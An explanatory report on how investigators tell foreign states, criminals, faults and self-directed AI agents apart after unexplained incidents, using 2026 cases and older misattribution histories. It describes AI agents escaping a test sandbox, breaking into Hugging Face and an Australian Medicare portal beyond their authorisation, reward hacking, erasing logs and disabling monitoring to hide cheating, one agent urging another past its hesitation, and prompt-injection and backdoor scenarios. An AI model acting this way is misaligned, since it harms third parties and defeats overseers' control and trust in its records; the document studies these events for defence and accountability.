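# Telling hostile AI from states, criminals and malfunctions when a national-security incident has no known cause

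## What attribution means and who the suspects are

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident, on whose orders, and with what confidence. The term is most common in cyber security, where an intruder can hide behind other people's computers, but the same problem arises whenever a government system fails, leaks or misleads its users and nobody claims responsibility. Officials used to choose from three broad explanations: a foreign state, criminals, or an ordinary fault. A fourth became realistic in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside systems without anyone ordering them to. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task by taking many actions of their own, such as running commands or browsing.

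There were reasons to suspect all four when a run of outages hit the United States in November 2026. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists a nationwide halt to flights that lasted for hours, days without core Microsoft services, and major disruption at banks. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, lost its internal network for classified information. A foreign state has an obvious interest in disabling that network. Criminals were plausible because the FBI was warning at the time that hackers had turned autonomous AI tools against companies (*'Seems like something'*, Raw Story, 2026). The software could also have failed on its own. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI," meaning superintelligence (*The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*,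 Lichtenberg, 2026).

The evidence best supports an ordinary fault. Mullin also told reporters of a "98 percent certainty" that this was not a cyberattack, and blamed new technology running on very old computers. Officials at a House hearing saw no sign of coordinated attacks, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, and Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, thought the outages were probably unrelated. Sources at the banks and the NSA told Congress that organisations had overloaded their own systems by installing many security updates at once, to close holes that AI models had found. That account reached the public second-hand, through a newspaper that Tangermann cites, but it would reconcile Mullin's two statements, since AI would be the reason for the rush to update and not the intruder. The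 phrase "it's the SI" fits both an AI intruder and a rush of updates, but responders would need to hunt for the intruder in the first case and slow down the updates in the second.

### The machine, the operator and the sponsor

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin's 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, separates three answers to the question of who is responsible: the machine the attack came from, the operator (the person who pressed the keys), and the sponsor (the party on whose behalf the operator acted).

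Lin describes an invented case in which a Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, aged 84, but someone in Greece has taken it over. That person is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's head is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer had mentioned having problems with something at the San Francisco facility.

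Finding the machine is mostly technical work. Investigators read the logs, find the address of Karen's computer, ask the internet provider for the subscriber's name, and search that computer for software that contacts Greece. Technical traces alone cannot show that George was at the keyboard, because a thief might have used his login, so investigators need other clues. In Lin's story, a US agency has infiltrated a private Chinese forum, where George asked about security at the San Francisco site eight days before the attack.

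Identifying the sponsor is harder still. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing between them takes political judgment as well as facts. Attributing an operation to a state is also a legal question. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes legal attribution from technical and political attribution, and only legal attribution counts towards establishing that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act.

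When an AI acts on no one's orders, investigators following this chain find no human operator. If an AI agent took George's place, the machine level would hardly change. The agent would run on some computer and its traffic would come from some address, so investigators could still follow the trail from Arkansas to Greece. But they would have no typing rhythm to match against a database, and a hacked webcam would show no one at the keyboard. The journal version of Lin's essay, also called *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, describes the perpetrator as "often a human being", which allows for operators that are not human.

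George also matters because investigators can trace George to an employer, a gang or a government. They can trace an AI agent to the company or customer running it, but that company or customer may have asked for something quite different. Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper from a US security think tank, that agents' actions may not map cleanly onto individual human operators and that accountability no longer depends on a single click or command. They want systems to record each agent's identity and what it was authorised to do, so that investigators can reconstruct how authority passed from one agent to the next. Without such records, an investigator who assumes that every intrusion has a human operator may settle on a suspect just because a server was in the wrong country. That would be misattribution, which means blaming the wrong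 actor or the wrong kind of cause.

An AI agent that exceeds its orders has human precedents. Lin mentions decentralised organisations, where a subordinate may take a leader's general aim further than the leader wanted. In a closer parallel, a navy ship from the fictional country of Elbonia fires a missile that damages a US ship in peacetime, and Elbonia says the captain acted alone. The United States would hold Elbonia responsible until Elbonia proved this, for instance by handing over the captain's orders and the ship's message traffic. Lin says this presumption of state responsibility arose because only states have had the means to build and use weapons of that kind. Private companies build and run AI agents, so the presumption applies poorly to governments. If it applies to anyone, it is the company, whose records of the agent's instructions and actions may be the equivalent of the ship's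 message traffic.

### What investigators look at

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) draws on the US intelligence community's 2018 guide to cyber attribution to describe the usual indicators, the observable traces that count for or against an explanation. Investigators start with tradecraft (the intruders' techniques and habits) and malware (the harmful software they used). Then they look for infrastructure, such as the servers that sent the malware its commands. They combine this with analysis of intent, or why someone would choose this victim, and with outside intelligence such as security companies' reports. They are supposed to consider competing theories throughout, and they usually finish by stating a confidence level, which describes how good the evidence is.

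Most of these indicators work by resemblance to earlier cases. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) gives the example of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which analysts blamed on North Korea's Lazarus Group after matching malware, domain names and internet addresses to earlier North Korean campaigns. In another case, the link was reused code. Agent.BTZ, malware from a 2008 attack on the US Department of Defense, shares a good deal of code with Snake, a later tool of the hacking group Turla. The method is less useful when the culprit has no known earlier cases, as was true of most AI agents in 2026.

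A fuller example is the security company Mandiant's 2013 report on a group it named APT1, which Lin retells. Much of the intrusion traffic came from address blocks belonging to internet providers in Shanghai. When the hackers used a Microsoft remote-access program, the keyboard setting was usually simplified Chinese. Their victims worked in industries that China had called strategic. Mandiant then found a Chinese army unit in the same area, Unit 61398, with a similar mission and resources, and named it as the sponsor with high confidence. The only alternative Mandiant conceded was that some other secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers had been doing the same job just outside the unit's gates.

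Mandiant never established the hackers' real names with certainty, but it profiled several of them and still named a sponsor. Investigators can therefore sometimes identify a sponsor without identifying the operators, and a state that uses AI agents in place of hackers may still be identifiable from its servers and choice of targets. An agent with no sponsor is a harder case, because looking for the organisation that best fits the servers and targets will tend to turn one up even if no organisation gave the order.

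Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, offer some protection against that because they treat attribution as a process for reducing uncertainty, not as a problem that is either solved or unsolvable. They divide the work into tactical analysis of how the intrusion worked, operational analysis of what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker carried it out, and strategic analysis of who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls from the tactical level to the strategic. Forensic traces can establish how an intruder got in, but a claim about motive is a hypothesis that needs testing, and more technical detail does not necessarily make it firmer.

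Rid and Buchanan allow that senior people sometimes suspect an attack before the technicians do, based on other intelligence, the political context or even intuition, and that this can usefully direct the forensic work. Mullin's remark about superintelligence was a strategic answer of this sort, given in public before the technical answers were available. Rid and Buchanan also observe that the effort spent on an incident depends on the damage it did. A company or agency may barely investigate a breach that did no obvious harm. If an AI agent strays into a government system and takes nothing of value, the breach could go unexplained for that reason alone.

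### Directed, self-directed and hostile AI

"AI did it" can mean several things. Directed AI is a tool used by a state, criminal or other person who wants the result. The FBI warned in November about hackers who use AI this way, and Raw Story reports that the bureau was concerned their attacks move too fast for human defenders. Attribution in such cases is fairly conventional, since there is still a person to find.

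A self-directed AI causes an incident that no person ordered, whatever the AI's reason. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to be involved at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI noticed the intrusion only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents' July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.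 It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the Medicare intrusion, which in Lin's terms is like Elbonia coming forward about its own captain.

Hostile AI is a narrower class, limited to self-directed AI whose own aims set it against a government or people. A hypothetical example is a system that breaks into a ministry's network to stop officials from shutting it down. The Medicare breach is evidence that an agent crossed a boundary, but calling that agent hostile would require further evidence that it had an aim directed against Australia.

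Misalignment and reward hacking can each lead an AI agent to do harm without aiming to. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise because developers train these systems partly by scoring their behaviour, and a score is only a rough measure of what the developers want. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. A similar agent with a network connection might break into somebody else's server if that were the easiest way to get a high score.

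This makes intent an especially unreliable indicator. Spies choose targets for their secrets, and criminals generally choose them for money. A reward-hacking agent may end up in a government database because it contains something useful for the agent's task. To an outsider, that choice could look senseless or exactly like espionage.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, classify reward hacking as a malfunction, alongside hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). They propose two categories of AI incident. In one, somebody attacks an AI system. In the other, the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. This second category includes both a state that runs cyber operations through an AI provider's accounts and an agent that hacks its reward. The grouping may suit incident responders,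 whose first job is to limit the harm, but it does not separate directed from self-directed AI, as attribution must. Classifying reward hacking as a malfunction also shows that the border between self-directed AI and an ordinary fault is partly a matter of labelling. The clear cases still differ in practice, because an agent that meets an obstacle can try another way round it, unlike a crashed server.

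### Explanations that combine

The four explanations can overlap. The Congressional Research Service notes that states sometimes direct private companies or criminal groups to carry out attacks for them, and the Chinese hacking group APT41 mixed state espionage with theft for profit. With a group like that, investigators have to determine separately for each operation whether it was the work of a state or of criminals.

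A fault can also give an AI agent access to systems it was meant to be kept away from. Suppose an engineer gets one setting wrong in a test environment that should have no internet connection. An agent working on a hacking exercise there reaches a real company's server and treats it as part of the exercise. The explanation should include both the wrong setting and the agent's choices, and fixing only the setting would leave an agent that attacks whatever it can reach.

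Outsiders can also take over an agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. The agent's owner is then in much the same position as Karen in Arkansas, whose machine took part in an attack without her knowledge.

In a data-poisoning attack, the human order comes long before the incident. A state might plant data in the material used to train a model, giving the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Months later, the trigger turns up in an ordinary file, and an agent built on the model starts copying documents to an outside address. The agent's logs accurately show no human instruction to do so. The attack has a sponsor but no operator, so investigators who attribute it to self-directed AI would wrongly clear the state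 that planned it.

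## Four views on treating AI as a suspect

Specialists disagree about how much attention investigators should give to the possibility that an AI acted on no one's orders. Some would treat the AI as a separate suspect, with its own hypothesis and specialists. Lawyers and US state attorneys general tend to regard AI as someone's tool, so they would attribute the incident to a developer, an operator or a government. Sceptics would look first for human attackers and ordinary faults, because these explain nearly all incidents. Many security practitioners are less concerned with the question at first, because they would begin their response the same way whoever was responsible.

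Much of the argument in 2026 was about the Hugging Face intrusion. That July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents, which should have had no internet access, got out through the service that supplied their software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

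### Self-directed AI as a separate suspect

Kraprayoon and Ee made a case for treating AI as a suspect four months before the intrusion, in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. They write about "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", meaning AI systems that could run an entire operation of the kind that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They thought such systems might be feasible before the end of the decade. They mostly discuss AI directed by states and criminals. But operators could lose control of an agent through a design flaw, sabotage by an adversary or unforeseen interactions with other agents, and it could then become "a threat actor in its own right". Kraprayoon and Ee consider this improbable but serious. They point out that a system built to slip past defenders and keep working inside a hostile network would also be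 good at resisting attempts to switch it off.

They suggest that US intelligence agencies make it a formal priority to collect intelligence on such agents and on adversaries' use of AI agents generally. This would help attribution by building up a stock of earlier cases to compare with a new intruder.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the July incident, which it calls the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. It advises organisations to "no longer assume" that sophisticated operations need continuous human direction, and not to expect the limits of human attention and coordination to hold attackers back. This affects attribution because the scale of an attack has often looked like a sign of a state. Many copies of one model can now try many routes into a network at once, day and night, a pattern that would otherwise suggest a large and well-paid team.

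According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also organised themselves, using the software-package service as a message board. Some looked for flaws, others hunted for credentials and others coordinated. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator following Lin's chain from machine to operator to sponsor would find that the operator was an AI agent taking instructions from another AI agent.

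Asking who stood to gain would not have helped much either. The security company Cyderes observes that the intruder had no grievance, no ransom to demand and no interest in Hugging Face except as a place where it might find an answer. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answer because they had cheated in an easier way. Some had read a public version of the grading code and believed they also had to show that they had exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Hugging Face probably could not have worked this out from its own logs.

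The July intrusion is good evidence that self-directed AI belongs on the list of suspects. It is weaker evidence for the independent actor Kraprayoon and Ee had in mind, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the work and locking the model away. OpenAI also has an interest in how people understand the episode. In its blog post, OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" for the world as well as the company, which makes it sound more like a general hazard than a failure of one firm's testing. Still, nobody seriously disputes that the agents acted without orders, and the state suing OpenAI relies on that fact too.

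### AI as someone's instrument

That state is California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for a danger to the public at large, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from risky practices. The complaint describes models that ignore instructions, cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. Someone who thought of AI as an actor in its own right could cite the same behaviour, but Bonta treats it as a set of defects in something OpenAI chose to build.

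*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. If he is right, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, much as a dog's owner cannot use that defence if they knew the dog bit.

OpenAI's technical report partly supports this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint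 may be fair, but a problem that every lab knows about is also easier to foresee.

Other states took the same position. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". A coalition of 15 states demanded accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI says an internal model got out of a test. The difference affects what the company did wrong, but not whether it is the right party to pursue. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, makes a more specific criticism in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. It accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove the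 models' behavioural safeguards to measure their full abilities, but argues that the company should then have relied more on other controls.

When a government fields the AI, the question is one of international law. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates the basic principle that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve AI. The principle is harder to apply because the rules the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 attribute human conduct to states. Rohit Gupta argues in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that existing law is still sufficient for now.

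Gupta starts from the work of other lawyers. According to Gupta, Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state is responsible for a system through the commander who chose to deploy it, provided that people control the system directly, can override it or only take its advice. Boutin does not extend this to fully autonomous systems that exceed their mandate. Paola Gaeta would, since a state official still deployed them. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, so that whatever they do counts as the state's own conduct. Gupta objects that this would be new law, with no basis in the existing rules.

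States must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights, and Gupta's own solution is to extend this duty to preventing harm by runaway AI systems. The state would then be at fault for its own failure of care, so the solution does not depend on what kind of thing an AI is. In the Medicare breach, an American company's agent entered an Australian government system, so Australia could in principle ask whether the United States had taken reasonable precautions. Gupta concedes that a state might answer that it had done its best, or that nobody could have predicted what such an opaque system would do. The duty to prevent cross-border harm also mostly concerns physical damage, while the known harm at Medicare was access to files.

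Gupta assumed that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist. That assumption looks more doubtful since agents broke out in 2026, although those agents belonged to a company, not a government.

Treating AI as an instrument has a more basic limit. It lets a court decide who should pay without establishing exactly what happened, because a company can be liable for an attack it neither wanted nor knew about. The people defending a network, however, need to know whether a human adversary is still inside it.

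### Ordinary causes first

The outages of November 2026 are a good argument for starting with ordinary explanations, since the most likely cause was a rush of updates, not an intruder.

Sceptics have made a similar argument about attackers. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, brought together about fifty experts from government, industry and academia. The group's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) records that they broadly agreed attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state hackers still relied on phishing, stolen credentials and known software flaws because those methods worked and paid well. One participant thought that rational attackers would not build new tools while the old ones still worked.

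The report came out in January 2026 but describes the middle of 2025, and a lot changed soon afterwards. Just Security cites results from Irregular, an AI security firm, in which leading models scored close to zero on expert-level attack exercises until mid-2025 and reached 60 per cent by late autumn. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Experts at the roundtable said that AI systems were circumventing safeguards only in controlled experiments, but there have since been real cases in the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions.

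However, the Chinese campaign fits the sceptics' larger point. AI did most of the work, but a state-sponsored group was behind it and wanted the results. An investigator who had ignored AI and looked for a state would have identified the right sponsor.

Self-directed AI is a harder case for the sceptics. In Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Can AI actually go rogue* (2026), Esti Peshin, who used to run the cyber division of Israel Aerospace Industries, says she doesn't think the Hugging Face agents deserve the word "rogue", because it implies that a system has its own lasting goals and actively tries to escape human oversight. These agents had a narrow objective and weakened safeguards, and they took the shortest route to that objective. Peshin therefore blames the design of the test. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher, also thought the incident revealed more about OpenAI's testing environment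 than about any new AI capability. Neil Lawrence, also at Cambridge, called the breach impressive but within the known abilities of the best models.

Later in August, OpenAI reported that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs to hide their cheating, and had been explicit about the deception in their written reasoning. This weakens part of Peshin's argument, because the models were trying to evade oversight, even if only to get a better score. Peshin objects to calling the agents hostile, but they were still self-directed, which is what a victim looking for a culprit needs to know. Lawrence's point may even support suspecting AI, because it implies that other advanced models could do the same.

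Such cases may also be very rare, which is another reason for doubt. *What OpenAI’s AI agent attack on Hugging Face means for defenders*, published by the cyber-insurance company Resilience, argues that the conditions behind the incident look nothing like what most defenders will face this year. OpenAI's tests after the incident support this view. A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

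But Hugging Face and the Australian government were not running the tests that got out of hand, so safer consumer products would not have protected them. The conditions may also be less unusual than Resilience suggests. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal". In his view, models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems.

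### Responding before anyone knows the culprit

According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who or what was behind it. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, it had already replaced two of them. Replacing a stolen credential shuts out a spy, a criminal or an AI agent equally well, which is the main reason not to wait for attribution.

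*Inside the OpenAI*, an analysis by the security vendor Trend Micro, says, "Telemetry reveals behavior, not intent." Telemetry is the automatic record of what happens on a system, and Trend Micro concludes that defenders should concentrate on what an agent does rather than why. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar argument based on the intruder's methods. It considers the operator's speed and autonomy new but its techniques familiar, so the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that executes code and watching over credentials. OpenAI emphasizes that the threat has changed, but agrees that the fundamentals are as important as ever, including strong authentication and "least privilege", which means giving each account only the access it needs.

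Steps like these are worth taking whatever caused the incident, and governments can prepare some of them in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options include crisis playbooks and exercises for attacks that are faster, more autonomous and harder to attribute.

OpenAI's experience in early July shows the limits of this approach. On 5 July its responders found that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of the software-package service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes, which would have been a sound response to almost any intruder. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July the agents found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face.

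The leaders handling the July incident did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or what that meant. Their repairs closed one route but left the source of the trouble in place, and OpenAI switched it back on. OpenAI could contain the incident without understanding its cause, but it needed to understand the cause to decide whether to resume.

### Where the views fit together

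A government could combine most of this advice. Suppose staff at a tax agency find an administrator account that nobody remembers creating. They can lock the account and save the logs before anyone has a theory about where it came from. Analysts can then check for a careless contractor or a known hacking group, while someone asks the large AI companies whether any of their agents have contacted the agency's network. If a company finds such contact, lawyers can work out who is responsible.

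The order of these steps can still cause conflict. Investigators who insist on eliminating every ordinary explanation first may wait weeks to call the AI companies, and nobody asks a company to search its records for a runaway agent without first suspecting one. People may also disagree about when the investigation is over. California needs only to identify OpenAI and show what it failed to do. An intelligence analyst would also want to rule out an outsider who had steered the agents, since that person could do it again with another company's model.

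### Points of disagreement

The remaining disputes concern six subjects, the first of which is the historical record. If investigators have usually mistaken ordinary faults for sophisticated attacks, adding AI to the list of suspects could make that error more common. But leaving AI off the list would repeat a past mistake if they have tended to blame the most familiar culprit. The record on AI is short and probably incomplete, because the number of known cases depends partly on how hard companies look, as the late discovery of the Medicare breach showed.

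A victim's logs may not be enough to tell agents from people if SANS is right that both make the same moves. A developer's records can be much more revealing because they may include an agent's written reasoning, but the developer may also be the defendant. The records may also have gaps. According to Associated Press, California's complaint says OpenAI had found agents able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

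People also differ over how much proof is enough, partly because they want to prove different things. California's case rests on what OpenAI should have foreseen, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack. A government that accuses another state of ordering an intrusion, or calls an AI hostile, is making a claim about purpose. Liability is a simpler question, but experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought it was often unclear who is responsible when an AI system fails or someone misuses it.

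A related argument is about which institutions should be involved. Kraprayoon and Ee look to the intelligence agencies, while the attorneys general can use subpoenas and the courts. The roundtable's experts repeatedly brought up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, as a link between industry and government, but worried that it lacked the staff and resources. An incident with no known cause might interest all of these bodies, or none of them might take responsibility for it.

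Investigators also start with a prior, the probability they give to an explanation before they consider the evidence from the incident. Sceptics would start with a very low prior for self-directed AI, because the known cases are few and came from AI companies' own tests. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. If that happens, a prior based on the experience of 2025 would be too low.

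Finally, people worry about different mistakes. Officials who blame a state for an AI agent's intrusion may punish a government that did nothing. In the worst case that Just Security considers, an autonomous operation spreads too far, or looks like an attack on nuclear command systems, and sets off a crisis before anyone can clarify what was intended. If officials instead blame an AI for a state's operation, the state escapes the consequences and can try again. People who most fear the nuclear crisis will want investigators to consider self-directed AI early, even if it is unlikely, while those more concerned about states evading blame will want strong evidence before accepting that nobody gave the order.

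## Past intrusions blamed on the wrong culprit

Investigators have several times suspected a foreign state when the intruder was a teenager or a criminal, but the suspicion was usually tentative and sometimes lasted only days. In the best-known American cases, the US government never had to retract a formal accusation against another government. In one of those cases, Moonlight Maze, the suspicion of a state appears to have been right.

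### Solar Sunrise

Early on the first Monday of February 1998, analysts at an Air Force monitoring centre in San Antonio, Texas, noticed a pattern among the hundreds of suspicious entries they saw every day. Somebody was using a flaw in the Solaris operating system to get into military networks, first through Harvard University and later through institutions in Utah and Texas. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the military had told its administrators in December to fix the flaw, but many had not.

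The United States was preparing for a possible war with Iraq at the time. Iraq had closed three sites to United Nations weapons inspectors in January, and Washington was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. The National Security Archive (2023), which published declassified files on the case, reports that attention turned to Baghdad because the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the very few internet gateways into Iraq. The intruders had also chosen systems an enemy might want to disrupt. The military used these unclassified systems for logistics, administration and accounting, and needed them to move its forces.

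Before investigators had got far, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Bill Clinton that a cyber war might have begun, perhaps started by Iraq. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said in a speech that October that officials had believed for several days that Iraq was trying to cripple the American build-up (Clarke 1998, *America's Fight against Terrorism*).

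Hamre remembered more doubt, telling Kozaryn (1998) in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that after about a week officials thought it was "probably hackers" but could not be sure because part of the trail ran overseas. Officials were still worried on 18 February, when the FBI told all its field offices in a memo, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department.

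The tracing was slow, partly for legal reasons. Investigators needed a court order to follow the trail beyond the nearest internet provider, and they sought nine as the attacks spread through servers in the Emirates, Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. Meanwhile, they steered the intruders towards systems that were already compromised and let them download worthless files. Netdex, an internet provider in Santa Rosa, California, also reportedly alerted the FBI after hackers used its computers to attack others (Route Fifty, *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack*, 1998).

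Investigators traced the intrusion to a house in Cloverdale, California. The culprits were two 16-year-olds and Ehud Tenenbaum, an older Israeli teenager known as "the Analyzer", who guided them. Identifying them took about three weeks.

Even then, Bill Zane, the owner of Netdex, doubted that a couple of teenagers could have carried out what Hamre had called the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. He pointed to activity that was methodical and went on almost every day, at all hours (*FBI Eyes Teens in Pentagon 'Attacks'*, 1998). But *Cyber Threats and the US Economy* (Serabian, 2000), a CIA official's statement to Congress, says that the teenagers got their tools from a university website. They installed programs to collect passwords, left a hidden way back in, and then repaired the original flaw so that nobody else could use it. They had downloaded even this repair,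 which looks like professional work, from another university's website.

Serabian adds that the intruders did not explore the contents of the computers they entered. This might have suggested that they were not working for a spy agency, which would want to read the files. It would have been weaker evidence that they were not working for Iraq, since an attacker planning to disable a logistics system would not need to read much of it first.

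Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's new centre for protecting infrastructure, told the Senate in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999* (Vatis, 1999) that investigators should not make assumptions until they have enough facts. He attributed the belief that Iraq was involved to the timing and the Gulf internet providers. His advice is sensible for investigators, but Hamre's job was different, because a president about to order air strikes needed to know that Iraq might be inside the supply system. "Perhaps" fairly described the evidence in the first week, though it would have been a mistake to act as if Iraqi involvement were settled.

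### Rome Laboratory

Four years earlier, an intrusion at Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State, had raised fears that North Korea would blame the United States, though nobody thought North Korea was the intruder.

A case study in the Federation of American Scientists' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996) reports that on 28 March 1994 the laboratory's administrators found a hidden program that was recording users' passwords. Two hackers who called themselves Datastream Cowboy and Kuji had been in its systems for five days. Agents traced most of the traffic to commercial internet providers in Seattle and New York, but could not follow it further in real time because it crossed too many systems in too many countries.

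An informant solved half of the problem on 5 April, eight days after the discovery. Three months earlier, Datastream had told the informant by email that he was 16, lived in the United Kingdom and liked to attack military sites because they were so insecure. He had also given out his home telephone number. British police monitored the line and found that someone in the house made fraudulent calls abroad whenever there was an intrusion at Rome.

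While police were waiting to catch the hacker online, he broke into a Korean atomic research institute and copied its data onto computers at the US Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Investigators did not know at first whether the institute was in North or South Korea. The United States was in sensitive talks with North Korea about its nuclear programme, and to the North Koreans the theft would have appeared to come from the US Air Force. They might have treated it as an act of war. Within hours, investigators established that the institute was South Korean. Until then, the Air Force was in the position of Karen in Lin's story, whose machine someone else was using to attack.

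Police searched the home of the boy, Richard Pryce, on 12 May and found a slow desktop computer. Kuji was much harder to identify and was still unknown when the case study appeared. It describes a far more skilled hacker who kept his calls too short to trace, coached Pryce through attacks that had failed, and received stolen files in return. Nobody knew what he did with the files. Kuji was Mathew Bevan, who was 21 at the time of the attacks according to ISC2's *30 Years After 2 Kids Broke into the Air Force* (2024), though an intelligence officer running a young recruit would fit the case study's description well. Bevan said he and Pryce were looking for evidence of alien anti-gravity technology, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024).

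### JPMorgan and Dyn

In August 2014, hackers stole data from the bank JPMorgan Chase just after the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia. Bloomberg reported on 27 August that the FBI was investigating whether the theft was retaliation (quoted in Dissent, 2014, *FBI Said to Examine Whether Russia Tied to JPMorgan Hacking*). The hackers' skill also raised suspicion of Russia, because they had used a previously unknown flaw in a bank's website and got through several layers of security, which experts thought was far beyond the ability of ordinary criminals (Nextgov, 2014, *Russian Government Might Be Behind New JPMorgan Hack*).

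The Daily Beast raised doubts from the start, noting that the hackers had left enough of a trail to suggest that the Russian government was not involved. A week later, the bank's own investigators had reportedly found that the stolen data had travelled to a large Russian city through computers that criminals could hire. But in October a senior official was still raising the possibility of retaliation, along with "mixed motives" (The Washington Times, 2014).

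In November 2015, prosecutors charged three men, Gery Shalon, Joshua Aaron and Ziv Orenstein, over a criminal business that included the JPMorgan attack. Fortune (2015) describes online casinos, schemes to push up share prices, and at least 75 shell companies and accounts. The contact details of millions of bank customers would be useful to people selling dubious shares. Andrei Tyurin, a Russian, later pleaded guilty to taking part in the hacking and agreed to forfeit more than $19 million, according to The Moscow Times (2019). The people who suspected Russia were therefore right about the hacker's country but wrong about who sponsored him. The charges came more than fourteen months after the first reports, although the FBI may have changed its mind long before it could charge anyone.

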